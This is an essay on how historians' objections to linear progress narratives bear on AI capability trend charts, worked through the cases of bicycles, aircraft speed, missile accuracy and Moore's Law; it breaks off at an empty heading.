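# What historians' objections to progress narratives imply for AI capability trend charts

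## What historians objected to in stories of progress

A trend chart plots a measure of performance against the date, usually with a fitted line. Much of the argument about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing relies on these charts. Researchers score successive systems on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing them), or estimate how much computation was used to train each one, then fit a line and extend it a few years ahead. Forecasters did the same earlier with aircraft, missiles and computer chips.

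Since the 1930s, historians of science and technology have objected to accounts that present the past as a single line leading up to the present. They mostly had books in mind, but people who make trend charts also leave things out, favor some events over others and connect what remains, so some of the historians' objections may also apply to charts.

### Lines drawn from the present

The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield gave the fault its usual name in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), after the English party that saw itself as the guardian of Parliament and liberty. Whig history presents the past as progress towards the present and rates people by how far they led to it. A historian who looks at the sixteenth century with modern freedom in mind will see Luther fighting for the future and the Catholics fighting for the past. He can then draw a line from Luther through a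 long succession of Whigs to modern liberty, and eventually forget that the line is "merely a mental trick of his" and take it for a line of causes. Butterfield thought the modern world came out of the collision between the two sides, and that in some cases both would have hated the result. Philosophers call the underlying mistake teleology, which means explaining a sequence of events by the end it is supposed to be heading for.

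The most useful part of Butterfield's book for reading charts is about abridgement. Butterfield attributed Whig history to the need to compress several centuries into one account, rather than to party loyalty. The historian Henry Hallam bitterly opposed the Reform Bill of his own day and still wrote Whig history about earlier reformers, while specialists who study the papers of one decade seldom write it. Anyone compressing centuries needs a rule for what to drop, and "keep whatever led to us" is a convenient one. Readers can't see that rule in the finished summary. They see only things that led to the present and conclude that history has a direction, when the direction came from the rule. William Cronon, in a 2012 essay for the American Historical Association, considered abridgement the deeper problem, since nobody can write history without it. A chart that reduces ten years of a whole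 field's work to fifteen dots is an extreme abridgement.

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who turned to history, found stories of progress in the sciences' own textbooks. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a science occasionally goes through a revolution, after which its practitioners see different problems and apply different standards. New textbooks then replace the old ones and mention only the older work that looks like a contribution to current problems. Students come away believing that generations of scientists worked on the same questions and added one brick each. Kuhn compared the image of science in these books to the image of a country's culture in a tourist brochure.

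Thomas Kuhn gave an example from Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity produces a motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo's theorem about falling bodies does take that form when put into Newton's mechanics, but Galileo hardly discussed forces. Newton had credited him with answering a question he had not asked, which hid the change in the question. Similarly, a chart maker who picks a measure today and applies it to old machines scores them on a test their builders had never heard of.

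### The bicycle, and the dates on a timeline

The popular history of the bicycle runs in stages, from an early pedalled "boneshaker" to the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing, then through Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 to the low-wheeled, chain-driven safety bicycle that people still ride. The story has a real basis in engineering. An article in *Scientific American* (1973) explained that pedals fixed to the front wheel carry the rider one wheel circumference per turn, perhaps 10 feet, so builders made the wheel larger. The largest wheels, 60 inches across, gave nearly 16 feet per turn. A modern chain drive gives 16 or more with small wheels. A chart of feet per pedal turn over time would therefore seem to show steady progress toward the modern bicycle.

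The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), describe many bicycle designs from the 1870s and 1880s. The Xtraordinary of 1878, the Facile of 1879 and the Club Safety of 1885 all tried to make the high-wheeler safer. Cyclists of the time took them as serious rivals, and some went into commercial production, but linear histories of the bicycle treat them as amusing aberrations. Lawson's Bicyclette, which features prominently in those histories, was a commercial failure. Pinch and Bijker attribute the apparent straight line of development to "retrospective distortion".

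Pinch and Bijker also asked what different groups wanted from a bicycle. The Ordinary's riders were young men with money and nerve who rode for sport, while convention expected women to ride tricycles. Pinch and Bijker held that a feature of a machine is a problem only if it is a problem for some group. The high saddle did not much worry the young men, but it kept another group off the road. Anyone who measures a good bicycle by feet per pedal turn has sided with the sporting riders, probably without noticing. The larger target was technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Paul Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, later argued that Pinch and Bijker had not gone far enough, because they also needed to explain the user groups themselves through wider changes in industry and culture.

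David Edgerton, in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), objected that standard timelines date technologies by their invention or first use, such as flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945, and the internet in 1965, although their heaviest use usually comes decades later. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, and the world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1950. A list of famous inventions also omits most inventions, since most fail.

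Edgerton's sharpest example is the coverage of NASA's unmanned X-43A, which flew for ten seconds at about Mach 7 in March 2004. A newspaper compared this flight only with the Wright brothers' and wrote of "a century's steady advance". But pilots had already flown the rocket-powered X-15 at Mach 6.7 in a programme that ended in 1968, and the B-52 bomber that carried the X-43A aloft had also carried the X-15.

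Heavy use does not show that a technology is important. Edgerton borrows the economic historians' test, which compares a technology with the best alternative to it. Robert Fogel compared American railways with canals and wagons, and found that railways had raised US output in 1890 by less than 5 per cent. Without them, the country would have reached that output a year or two later. Edgerton admits that such imagined histories are unsatisfactory, but he thinks any claim of importance relies on one, usually unstated. A performance curve does not include this comparison with the best alternative.

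Edgerton also argues that belief in a technology can help it succeed. In the late nineteenth century engineers had to choose between alternating and direct current. Alternating current was better in some respects and worse in others, but in his account the conviction that it would be better in the long run settled the choice and attracted the work that made it better. This is a self-fulfilling expectation, a forecast that comes true partly because people plan, invest and compete by it. Direct current was still used where it suited, for instance in the 1961 electric link under the English Channel. Reviewing *The Shock of the Old* in the *London Review of Books*, Edward Tenner noted that hype can win grants and capital, and that a project nobody backs will not succeed.

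### Ladders and bushes

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould came closest to criticising trend charts directly. He began with pictures of evolution. The habit of arranging living things on a ladder is older than evolutionary theory. *From the Chain of Being to the Ladder of Creation* traces it to a fixed ranking of nature, which late eighteenth-century writers turned into a sequence in time with humans at the end. The standard museum version is a row of horse skeletons, from the small, many-toed *Hyracotherium* of some 55 million years ago to the large, single-toed *Equus*.

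Gould argued that horses evolved as a branching bush, not a ladder. Between 18 and 15 million years ago, at least nineteen new species of horse branched off in North America alone, and sixteen grazing species then lived there side by side. Of the twenty-four pairs of ancestor and descendant that the palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden could identify with confidence, five showed a decrease in size. One dwarf genus, *Nannippus*, kept three toes and died out only about two million years ago. Had it survived and *Equus* not, there would be no famous story of horses growing larger and losing their toes. The ladder is easy to draw only because most branches of the horse family died out. Rats, bats and antelopes flourish in so many branches that nobody can pick one as the main line. Gould called this "life's little joke". A clean line on a chart can likewise mean that the competitors died out.

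### Building a trend chart

Anyone making a trend chart has to choose a measure, the points and a scale, fit a line, and decide whether to extend it. A small population that Gould invented for a narrower purpose can illustrate these steps. A hundred people each weigh 50 pounds, the least a person in this population can weigh and live. Fifteen start eating, and their average weight rises to 75 pounds after six months, 100 after a year and 150 after two years. The other eighty-five stay at 50.

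The mean weights are 50, 53.75, 57.5 and 65 pounds. A line fitted by least squares, the method that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical misses, passes through every point because the mean rises by exactly 7.5 pounds a year. Extended to ten years from the start, the line reaches a mean of 125 pounds, for which the fifteen eaters would have to average 550. Every number on the chart is right and the fit is perfect, but "people here are getting heavier" is false of eighty-five people in a hundred. A close fit shows that the average moved smoothly, but not whose weight changed or whether they can keep gaining.

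Most technology charts use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. If a quantity follows y = y₀ × 2^(t/T), where t is time in years and T is the time the quantity takes to double, then log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. Something that goes from 10 to 80 in six years has doubled three times, so T is two years, and six more years on the same line would take it to 640. This scale suits anything that grows by multiplication, and it fits early and late values on one page. It also makes large errors look small, because a point at twice the predicted value sits the same short distance above the line whether the prediction was 10 or 10,000. A small error in the doubling time leads to a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. With a doubling time of two years, a quantity multiplies by 32 in a decade, and with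 two and a half years it multiplies by 16.

The best check on a fitted trend is an out-of-sample test, which compares the trend with results that appeared after it was fitted, because a flexible enough curve can pass through any points its maker has already seen.

### Why record holders need care

Many charts plot only the results that set a new record, joined by a frontier line. A record can never fall, so this line rises or stays flat whatever the rest of the field does. Its upward direction is not evidence of anything until one knows how many attempts were made.

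A record can rise with the number of attempts even if nobody gets better. Suppose every attempt is a random draw from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. If the chance that one draw falls below some value x is Φ(x), the chance that all n draws do is Φ(x)ⁿ. As n grows, x has to increase to keep that chance at one half. The expected best of 10 draws is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.5 for 100 draws and 3.2 for 1,000. If scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the expected record rises from about 123 to 138 to 149 while the typical attempt stays at 100.

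More attempts can raise the record even if the average attempt doesn't improve. If results follow a bell curve, this effect shrinks as attempts accumulate. Going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the expected record by about one standard deviation, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only about 0.7. A record that climbs by equal amounts over many years, without an explosion in the number of attempts, therefore needs some other explanation, and improvement is the obvious one. But extreme results may be less rare than a bell curve allows. If the logarithm of performance follows an exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in attempts adds nearly the same amount to the expected record, about 2.3 units. Exponential growth in attempts would then produce a straight frontier line on a logarithmic chart with no change in the average. A chart maker can avoid mistaking this for improvement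 by counting the attempts and plotting the median alongside the record.

Records can also hide improvement. A reviewer of Gould's book in the *Los Angeles Times* (1996) described a cycling race across the United States in which the record fell from over 12 days to under 8 in the first decade, then stood for five years, even as half the riders routinely beat the earlier records. Gould's own example was baseball, where seven players hit safely in at least 40 per cent of their times at bat in some season between 1900 and 1930, but nobody has done so since 1941. Gould argued that these exceptional seasons disappeared because everyone was playing better, which shrank the spread around an unchanged average, though fans took their disappearance as decline.

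The frontier line is still a valid way to show what the best machine can do. Showing this doesn't require data on mediocre machines. It is an error, though, to read the line as a description of the whole field.

### The defence of present-minded history

Some historians took Butterfield's warning so far that any judgement from the present embarrassed them. Butterfield himself had allowed that studying the past with reference to the present might in some sense be inescapable. He also broke his own rule in his 1949 book on the origins of modern science, which, as Nick Jardine recalls in *Whigs and Stories* (2003), exalted the Scientific Revolution in recognisably Whig terms.

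In his 1979 essay "In Defence of Presentism", the philosopher David Hull argued that historians cannot set aside what they know, because they need present knowledge to make sense of the evidence and must write in language that living readers understand. But they should not attribute present-day meanings and beliefs to people in the past. This seems right for charts too. It is fine to time an old computer on a modern test, as long as nobody claims that its designers were trying to pass it.

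The physicist Steven Weinberg went further in his 2015 essay "Eye on the Present", arguing that the sciences, unlike politics and art, make progress that later scientists can recognise. Physicists now know why the planets move as they do, he argued, and a historian who refuses to say which earlier astronomers were closer to the truth has left out part of what happened. His argument is strong where the same quantity is measured throughout, such as aircraft speed from 1930 to 1960, but weaker where the winners also set the test, as with the bicycle.

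Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of chemistry, complicated the charge of Whiggishness in a 2009 essay on phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies give off. Chemists remember Antoine Lavoisier as the man who got rid of phlogiston, and historians often call that story Whiggish, meaning that it judges the past by present knowledge. But Lavoisier thought that oxygen was the source of acidity and that heat was a weightless fluid, and modern chemistry rejects both ideas. People who celebrate him as simply right are applauding the side that won, since judging honestly by present knowledge would be kinder to the phlogiston chemists. The distinction is useful for charts, because a measure applied evenly to winners and losers is very different from a list of winners.

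Gould was criticized too. In his review of the book, *Human Chauvinism* (1997), Richard Dawkins accepted the statistical argument as correct but only mildly interesting, and thought the case against progress in evolution was flawed. Much of their dispute is about what to measure, and each can be right about his own quantity. Gould counted complexity across all of life, most of which is still bacteria. Dawkins had in mind the way particular lineages accumulate adaptations, as predators and prey do when they compete.

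None of the critics claimed that nothing improves or that nobody can measure improvement. Gould argued that baseball players got better, and he granted that the trends in horses' teeth and toes were real along the path that museums show. Edgerton wrote that the world is changing radically. Pinch and Bijker agreed that with hindsight one can collapse the history of the bicycle into a line, and denied only that the successful steps were the only possible ones. These critics objected to what people infer from the line: that the whole field moved along it, that it was the only possible path, or that it must continue.

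### Four questions for any chart

The first question about a chart is what its number combines. Aggregation means combining different technologies, tasks or skills into one quantity or line, and it misleads when the parts did not move together. This is the only fault in Gould's mean weight. It covers everybody, with no one selected after the event, and the chart misleads even without extrapolation. Plotting the parts separately shows whether they moved together.

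Milestone choice is the decision about which events, systems or tasks count as data points, whereas aggregation is how the included ones are combined. Frontier lines, which keep only records, and timelines of first uses both depend on such a choice. Even a choice that is disclosed, made in advance and sensible for one purpose can give a false picture for another. Changing the rule, for example by plotting all systems instead of the best ones or widespread use instead of invention, shows whether the slope persists.

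Hindsight selection means choosing the points, the measure or the period because of how things later turned out. Unlike milestone choice, it concerns what the chart maker already knew when making the rule. Lawson's Bicyclette is on the list because the safety bicycle won. Somebody drawing up a list by sales in 1885 would have left it off. A rule fixed before the outcome is known cannot have this fault, which is why out-of-sample tests are so valuable and why a trend announced in advance deserves more trust than one discovered afterwards.

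Implied inevitability is the suggestion that a line will continue whatever people decide. Because it concerns the part of the chart with no data, a chart can pass every check on its past and still mislead about its future. An out-of-sample test helps less here, since a line may hold because people plan by it, as with alternating current. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued this about missile accuracy, and the same difficulty arises with Moore's Law, the long-running forecast of how many components engineers can fit on a chip. The question to ask is who has to do what, and at whose expense, for the next point to land on the line, and whether they could choose not to.

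## Two military performance curves: aircraft speed and missile accuracy

A favourite success story among forecasters is a chart of aircraft speed. The writer Kevin Kelly tells it in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft since the Wright brothers and extended the curve. The curve reached orbital speed within four years and the speed needed to reach the Moon soon after. At the time, even space enthusiasts expected a Moon landing in about 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and American astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969.

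Kelly relies on *The Spike*, by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, and prints a chart that appears to come from Joseph Martino's 1972 textbook on forecasting. The story goes back to *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961) by G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction. Stine was working closely with a former chief of the Air Force office, so he may well have heard it from an insider. In Kelly's version, the generals wanted to know which aircraft to fund. Stine says the officers drew the curve to persuade people that space flight was coming and "that the Air Force should get moving". They predicted orbital velocity for late 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, shortly afterwards. Stine does not mention a Moon landing as part of the prediction.

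Stine was writing four years after Sputnik, and neither he nor Kelly reproduces a copy of the chart from before the launch. The officers may have written down the right year in 1953. But people retell this story because the prediction came true, and if other offices drew curves that failed, those curves have dropped out of the record. So hindsight selection can affect which charts we see as well as which points appear on them.

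### From the horse to the rocket

Stine's method is to plot the top speed of any device against its date. People run at 10 mph in 30,000 BC and ride horses at 30 mph in 2000 BC. Ships reach 40 mph by 1800. Trains go from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. The aeroplane starts at 30 mph in 1903 and reaches the speed of sound (Mach 1) in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952, then its curve begins to level off as the ballistic rocket takes over. Stine saw that each device's curve was steep at first and then flat, and that only a new kind of device produced the next jump.

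Forecasters can reasonably defend joining such points. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) notes that the performance of different products, from different manufacturers and design approaches, often falls close to a single curve. That regularity is real and useful when the products do the same job, but it is harder to identify a job that a horse and a ballistic rocket share.

The choice of vehicles also decides the forecast. Kelly gives the air speed record as 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h in 1953, when an F-100 fighter set it. That is 4.3 doublings in 48 years, or one every 11 years. At that rate, aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in about 2003. Stine uses faster aircraft, which reached Mach 1 in 1947 and Mach 2 in 1952. Doubling every five years would have led to orbit in about 1971. To go from Mach 2 in 1952 to orbit in 1957, speed had to double every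 16 months. Stine recognised that a steady exponential was too slow, and says that the curve still bent upwards on logarithmic paper.

Most of the bend comes from switching the line from aeroplanes to rockets, which looks like a sudden acceleration. Germany's V-2 rocket reached roughly 5,500 km/h in 1942, more than four times the F-100's record of eleven years later. From the V-2 to Sputnik, the speed of rockets doubled about every six years, which is fast but not explosive.

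### Why Sputnik flew in 1957

Kelly's claim that none of the technology for these journeys existed in 1953 is too strong. In 1948 a group of civilian scientists advised the US military that a satellite was clearly feasible, but that nobody had shown a use that would justify its cost, and recommended waiting. In October 1954 the scientists planning the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme running from July 1957 to the end of 1958, called on governments to launch satellites as part of it. The United States and the Soviet Union both took up the idea, and Sputnik flew three months after the programme opened.

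The year therefore depended partly on a conference timetable, which no speed curve includes, and partly on engineering, since the Soviet rocket that carried Sputnik had made its first successful long-range flight only that August. An earlier American decision could have brought the first satellite forward, and a lack of interest in both countries could have delayed it. The curve's makers were right about the date without identifying what determined it.

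They still did better than many informed people. The editor's introduction to Stine's essay lists some forecasts made just after Sputnik. The planetarium director I. M. Levitt put a Moon trip at about 2000. *Look* magazine, pooling scientific opinion at the start of 1958, expected the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Stine himself said 1967. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so anyone who trusted the steep curve would have come closer than any of them. But experts who could see the rockets and the budgets caught up quickly. By January 1960, *Look* had again asked well-informed sources, and it now expected men in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969.

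Stine extended the same curve in 1961 and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The curve steepened even on a logarithmic scale, which allowed it to reach infinity at a finite date. He took this as evidence that a major scientific breakthrough was coming. By similar reasoning, he expected anyone born after 2000 to live forever, barring accidents. Broderick (1997), posting part of *The Spike* to a mailing list, called the trend curves "totally bogus", describing them as lines joining several unrelated histories. When Broderick asked him about the old projections, Stine did not back away from them. The same method produced the successful prediction for 1957 and the failed one for 1982, and nobody could have told from the fit to past data which would fail.

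### "The inevitable climb"

The Air Force's own writing shows how easily a curve like this becomes a story about destiny. In "The Inevitable Climb to Space", published in the winter 1958–59 issue of the *Air University Quarterly Review*, General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, described experimental aircraft as "rungs on the ladder to space" and held that man had been destined to go there since he first flew a machine. He called even the P-40, a fighter from the early part of the Second World War, "for all intents and purposes, a pioneer space vehicle". This is a clear example of Whig history, because it treats the P-40 as a step toward space when its designers wanted a fighter.

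White also claimed that the service had always wanted greater speed, longer range and higher altitude, from the Wright brothers onward. And he insisted that air and space were a single field of operations. That doctrine was useful to the Air Force in 1958, when the Army, the Navy and the new civilian agency NASA all had claims on space, because it implied that space already belonged to the Air Force.

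White named two aircraft then under development, the B-70 bomber and the F-108 interceptor. The government cancelled the F-108 in 1959, and only two B-70s ever flew. *The Rise and Fall of Dyna-Soar*, Houchin's history of Air Force hypersonic research from 1944 to 1963, covers the service's piloted space glider, which was also cancelled. The Air Force never found a military job for people in space that the government would pay for.

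Top speeds then levelled off. The jet record of about 3,530 km/h, which an SR-71 set in 1976, still stands. The crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at nearly 40,000 km/h in 1969, and no crew has travelled appreciably faster since. Concorde carried passengers at Mach 2 from 1976 to 2003, but ordinary airliners cruise at about the speed they did in the 1960s. Physics explains only part of this. A satellite in low orbit needs to travel at 28,000 km/h and no faster, while for airliners the fuel bills and the sonic boom mattered more than the hours saved. White's constant goal lasted only while someone was willing to pay for more speed.

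### What missile accuracy consists of

The rocket that launched Sputnik was an intercontinental missile, and the second curve shows the accuracy of such missiles. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie, traces the history of American and Soviet missile guidance over several decades.

Long-range missiles use inertial guidance. Gyroscopes sense rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration. A computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity and adds up the velocities to get position, without any outside signal. The system steers only during the few minutes the engines burn. The warhead then coasts for perhaps half an hour, so where it lands depends mainly on its position and velocity when the engines stop.

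According to MacKenzie, the American MX missile's warheads land on average within 100 metres of the target after a flight of 8,000 kilometres. On a round Earth that does not rotate and has no air, a warhead needs a speed of about 6,800 metres per second to travel that far, and each extra metre per second carries it about 4.3 kilometres too far. By this rough calculation, an inertial guidance system has to get the final speed right to about 2 centimetres per second, or roughly three parts in a million, to achieve that accuracy.

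Analysts usually express accuracy as circular error probable, the radius of the circle in which half the warheads would land. Published estimates vary between sources. Rounded, they run like this:

| Missile | Based | Entered service | Circular error probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman I | land | 1962 | about 2,000 m |
| Minuteman II | land | 1965 | 500–600 m |
| Minuteman III | land | 1970 | about 400 m, later about 200 m |
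| MX | land | 1986 | about 100 m |
| Polaris A-3 | submarine | 1964 | about 900 m |
| Poseidon | submarine | 1971 | about 450 m |
| Trident I | submarine | 1979 | about 400 m |
| Trident II | submarine | 1990 | about 100 m |

Between Minuteman I and MX, the error halved about every five and a half years. On a logarithmic scale, the land-based missiles form a fairly straight line. The trend is no longer straight when the submarine missiles are added, because their accuracy hardly improved between 1971 and 1979. A line through the best missile at each date would hide that plateau, as well as the older missiles that stayed in their silos for years after a better one arrived.

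### Who wanted it

The plateau was partly deliberate. For Poseidon, the Navy chose to load each missile with many small warheads rather than a heavier, more accurate type suited to attacking missile silos. The Navy saw its submarines mainly as a force that would survive an attack and retaliate, and retaliation against cities or airfields did not need extreme accuracy. Some politicians thought extreme accuracy was dangerous because it might tempt one side to strike first. In 1971 the Senate rejected proposals to fund it.

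Aircraft navigation is the more telling comparison, because it used the same principle. An airliner that drifts by a nautical mile in an hour can still find its airport, so airlines cared more about reliability and cost than about greater accuracy. Innovation in aircraft navigation was still rapid. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), a collection of essays, MacKenzie traces the history of the laser gyroscope, which detects rotation with light instead of a spinning wheel. Engineers first had a working prototype in 1963 and a practical one in 1975. The crucial step in its acceptance was Boeing's decision to use it in the 757 and 767. MacKenzie reports that those involved saw this as a technological revolution, but it did not transform the best achievable accuracy, and strategic missiles kept using mechanical gyroscopes.

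A chart that shows only missile accuracy reflects a choice about what counted as better. In 1960 a chart maker might just as well have plotted range, warhead power, or the minutes needed to launch. Accuracy became the obvious measure after planners decided they wanted to destroy silos.

### Trends that people keep going

Economists such as Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described persistent patterns of technical change as "natural trajectories". MacKenzie objects to both words. "Natural" can mean what people take for granted as the next thing to do or what nature produces, and readers move from the first meaning to the second. "Trajectory" is more misleading because it suggests a thrown stone, which needs only physics once someone has thrown it, whereas a technology needs people to keep working to advance it. MacKenzie writes that such a pattern has momentum, "but never momentum of its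 own".

MacKenzie argues instead that a trajectory is a self-fulfilling expectation. The essay's clearest example is supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed that speed would increase about tenfold every five years. The designer of a machine called the ETA-10 told MacKenzie that he had therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect a factor of about four from better components, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors at once. The expectation also discouraged more daring designs, which would have cost more and might have failed. Each machine that met the target then added another data point to the trend.

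With missiles, the mechanism worked partly through opponents. People who disliked growing accuracy often believed that nothing could stop it, least of all an arms control agreement, so they did not try. MacKenzie says their failure to oppose it helped make it possible. He also thinks determinism attracts outsiders because nuclear politics, like the politics of any office, is intricate and boring to strangers. Determinism offers them "memorable but misleading simplicities" instead, he writes in a passage from *Inventing Accuracy* that the novelist Ned Beauman (2020) copied onto a blog.

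MacKenzie does not claim that belief is enough to sustain a trend. In the 1960s people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, and governments spent heavily on that expectation, but the trend ended. Kelly makes a similar argument against self-fulfilling prophecy in general, noting that batteries have not improved as fast as computer chips even though investors would love them to. He adds that some steady trends were under way before anyone noticed them. These are good objections to the view that expectation creates trends from nothing, but they are weaker against MacKenzie's view that expectation helps select and steady a trend that is already physically possible.

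### Could accuracy have gone otherwise?

MacKenzie shows that improvements in missile accuracy depended on laboratories, budgets and customers who cared about accuracy, so the trend would have stopped without them. We cannot tell from the history of the guidance laboratories alone how easily that could have happened.

There were strong reasons to keep improving missile accuracy. A standard rule of thumb makes a warhead's effectiveness against a silo proportional to Y^(2/3)/C², where Y is its explosive power and C its circular error probable. Halving the error multiplies effectiveness by four, and getting the same gain from a bigger bomb takes eight times the explosive power, so anyone who wants to destroy silos will eventually want accuracy. Soviet designers pursued it too, though they lagged behind. Even the Navy eventually did, and Trident II was about as accurate as MX. In 1977 the Carter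 administration offered the Soviet Union an arms control package that included a cap on missile flight tests, which would have slowed improvement on both sides, but Moscow rejected it.

That evidence suggests that the pace and dates could easily have been different, but that the direction was much harder to change while two hostile states had silo-based missiles aimed at each other. The direction depended on wanting to destroy silos, however, and for about two decades one of the two American services with long-range missiles largely lacked that aim. A student response on MIT OpenCourseWare complains that MacKenzie dispels illusory barriers to intervention without showing how to intervene. The criticism is partly fair, but the flight-test cap was one way to intervene, although it required Moscow's agreement.

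### Kwajalein and a real war

Every figure in the accuracy table depends on test flights. The US Air Force fires test missiles from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, about 6,800 kilometres across the Pacific. In a war with the Soviet Union, missiles would have flown north, over the Arctic. Gravity varies slightly from place to place and accelerometers cannot sense it, so the guidance system relies on a map of the gravity field. The weather over the target would differ too. Crews also prepare test missiles with some care, and nobody has ever launched hundreds at short notice.

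Besides measuring how far each test warhead landed from its target, guidance engineers used flight data to estimate the error from each gyroscope and accelerometer. They then calculated how those errors would affect a missile's accuracy on a northern route, using satellite measurements of gravity along the way. The physics is well established, and inertial systems built on it guide aircraft across oceans every day.

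MacKenzie argues that someone still has to judge whether a missile test resembles war closely enough, and that these judgements varied with people's positions. Supporters of bombers, which competed with missiles for money, were quick to doubt the accuracy figures. He describes a "certainty trough" in which the people closest to the work know its weak points and the people hostile to it distrust all of it, while the managers and users in between are the most confident.

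Doubts of this kind matter more as a trend continues. If flying north added a fixed, unsuspected error of 300 metres, it would hardly show in Minuteman I, which had a scatter of about 2,000 metres. For MX, the error would be three times the scatter seen in tests, and the warheads would land close together in the wrong place. The improvement at Kwajalein would be real, but most of the latest gains would be lost in use. Benchmark tasks can differ from real work in a similar way.

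Nobody has used these missiles in war, but other weapons show how such a gap appears. In February 1991 the radar of an American Patriot air defence battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers in a warehouse near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Investigators traced the failure to an error of 0.0001 per cent in how the software represented time. The error had grown because the battery had been running continuously for about a hundred hours, far longer than its designers planned. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argues that even extensive testing cannot make a defence against nuclear weapons trustworthy, since a single bomb that gets through is devastating. Even use in war does not always settle how well a weapon works. MacKenzie notes that after the Gulf War, Patriot's defenders and critics drew radically different conclusions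 from the same events.

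## Moore's Law: one line through many products

The Minuteman II missile's guidance computer was one of the first computers built from integrated circuits, chips that hold many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made in the early 1960s. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at one of those firms, Fairchild Semiconductor, used data from a handful of chips to forecast how many components a chip would hold ten years later. His forecast grew into Moore's Law, the trend people usually cite when they argue that technology advances on a schedule.

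### What Moore plotted

Moore's article, in the trade magazine *Electronics*, was about cost. Processing a silicon wafer costs much the same however many components go on it, so fitting in more makes each one cheaper. But wafers have random defects, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one and fail. As components are added to a chip, the cost per component therefore falls at first and then rises, and at any date it is lowest at some particular number of components. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), reads that number off Moore's curves as about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965.

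Moore then turned from cost curves to actual chips. He plotted the number of components at five points, from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip still in development, and found that it doubled about once a year. At that rate, sixteen doublings from 1959 would give 65,000 components in 1975.

The two halves of the argument do not quite match. Going from 10 to 50 in three years means doubling every 15 or 16 months, and ten more years at that pace gives only about 11,000 components. If the two numbers had been 8 and 64, the doubling time would have been exactly a year. A slightly different reading of a small graph changes the forecast sixfold, so five points could not support a precise forecast.

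Moore checked the forecast himself at an engineering conference in 1975. His newest example was a 16,384-bit memory chip called a charge-coupled device, which Intel, the company he had since co-founded, was about to introduce. According to Tuomi, Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and then reasoned as if it had 64,000. Tuomi concludes that the prediction was wrong, but Ethan Mollick, who published a history of the law in 2006 while at MIT, thought it quite accurate. At 32,000 components, the forecast was too high by one doubling, or a single year's growth on Moore's line. That is a very good result for a ten-year extrapolation from five points, though a logarithmic scale also makes such an error look small.

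### A law with several definitions

In the same 1975 talk, Moore changed both the rate he forecast and the quantity he measured. He calculated that chips had become about 20 times larger since 1959 and that finer lines fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together gave a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to clever design that left less silicon unused. Charge-coupled devices wasted so little space that he thought designers could gain almost nothing more this way, and he forecast that by about 1980 the number of components per chip would double only every two years.

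Then charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation corrupted their data, and the slowdown came almost at once. Moore had predicted the new slope correctly but not when it would begin, and his reason for expecting it turned out to be partly mistaken. He had also switched from counting components on the cheapest chip to counting them on the most complex one. By 1979 he was calling the line a limit, on a graph where most of Intel's chips fell between ten and a thousand times below it.

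Other people changed the law further, and Tuomi traces the main versions.

| When | What doubles | How often | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | every year | about 1,000 times |
| 1975 | components on the most complex chips | every two years | 32 times |
| 1980s | transistors on a chip | every 18 months | about 100 times |
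| 1990s | computing power at a fixed price | every 18 months | about 100 times |

Moore always denied having said 18 months. He recalled that an Intel colleague got the figure by combining the two-year rule with the rise in clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work. Tuomi doubts this account because clock speeds rose slowly in the 1980s, when people were already citing the figure. Evidence from the period also contradicts the price version. Economists who adjusted for quality found that computer prices fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year between the 1950s and the 1980s, halving every two or three years.

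The graph's meaning also changed. Moore's 1975 chart has no points between 1965 and 1968. He later explained that he had left out the chips from those years because none came close to what was possible. Their points would have fallen below the line. Leaving them out made sense for a graph of the frontier, but in 1977 his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted it in *Science* under the label "circuit complexity versus time of introduction", without telling readers that it showed only the most complex chips. Mollick argues that Noyce's articles gave the public its picture of unbroken growth.

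*It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) treats this as a strength, arguing that the law cannot end because its definition changes with the industry. That may accurately describe how people use the phrase, but if the definition can always change, no result could count against the law, so it is no longer a forecast.

### Moore's band

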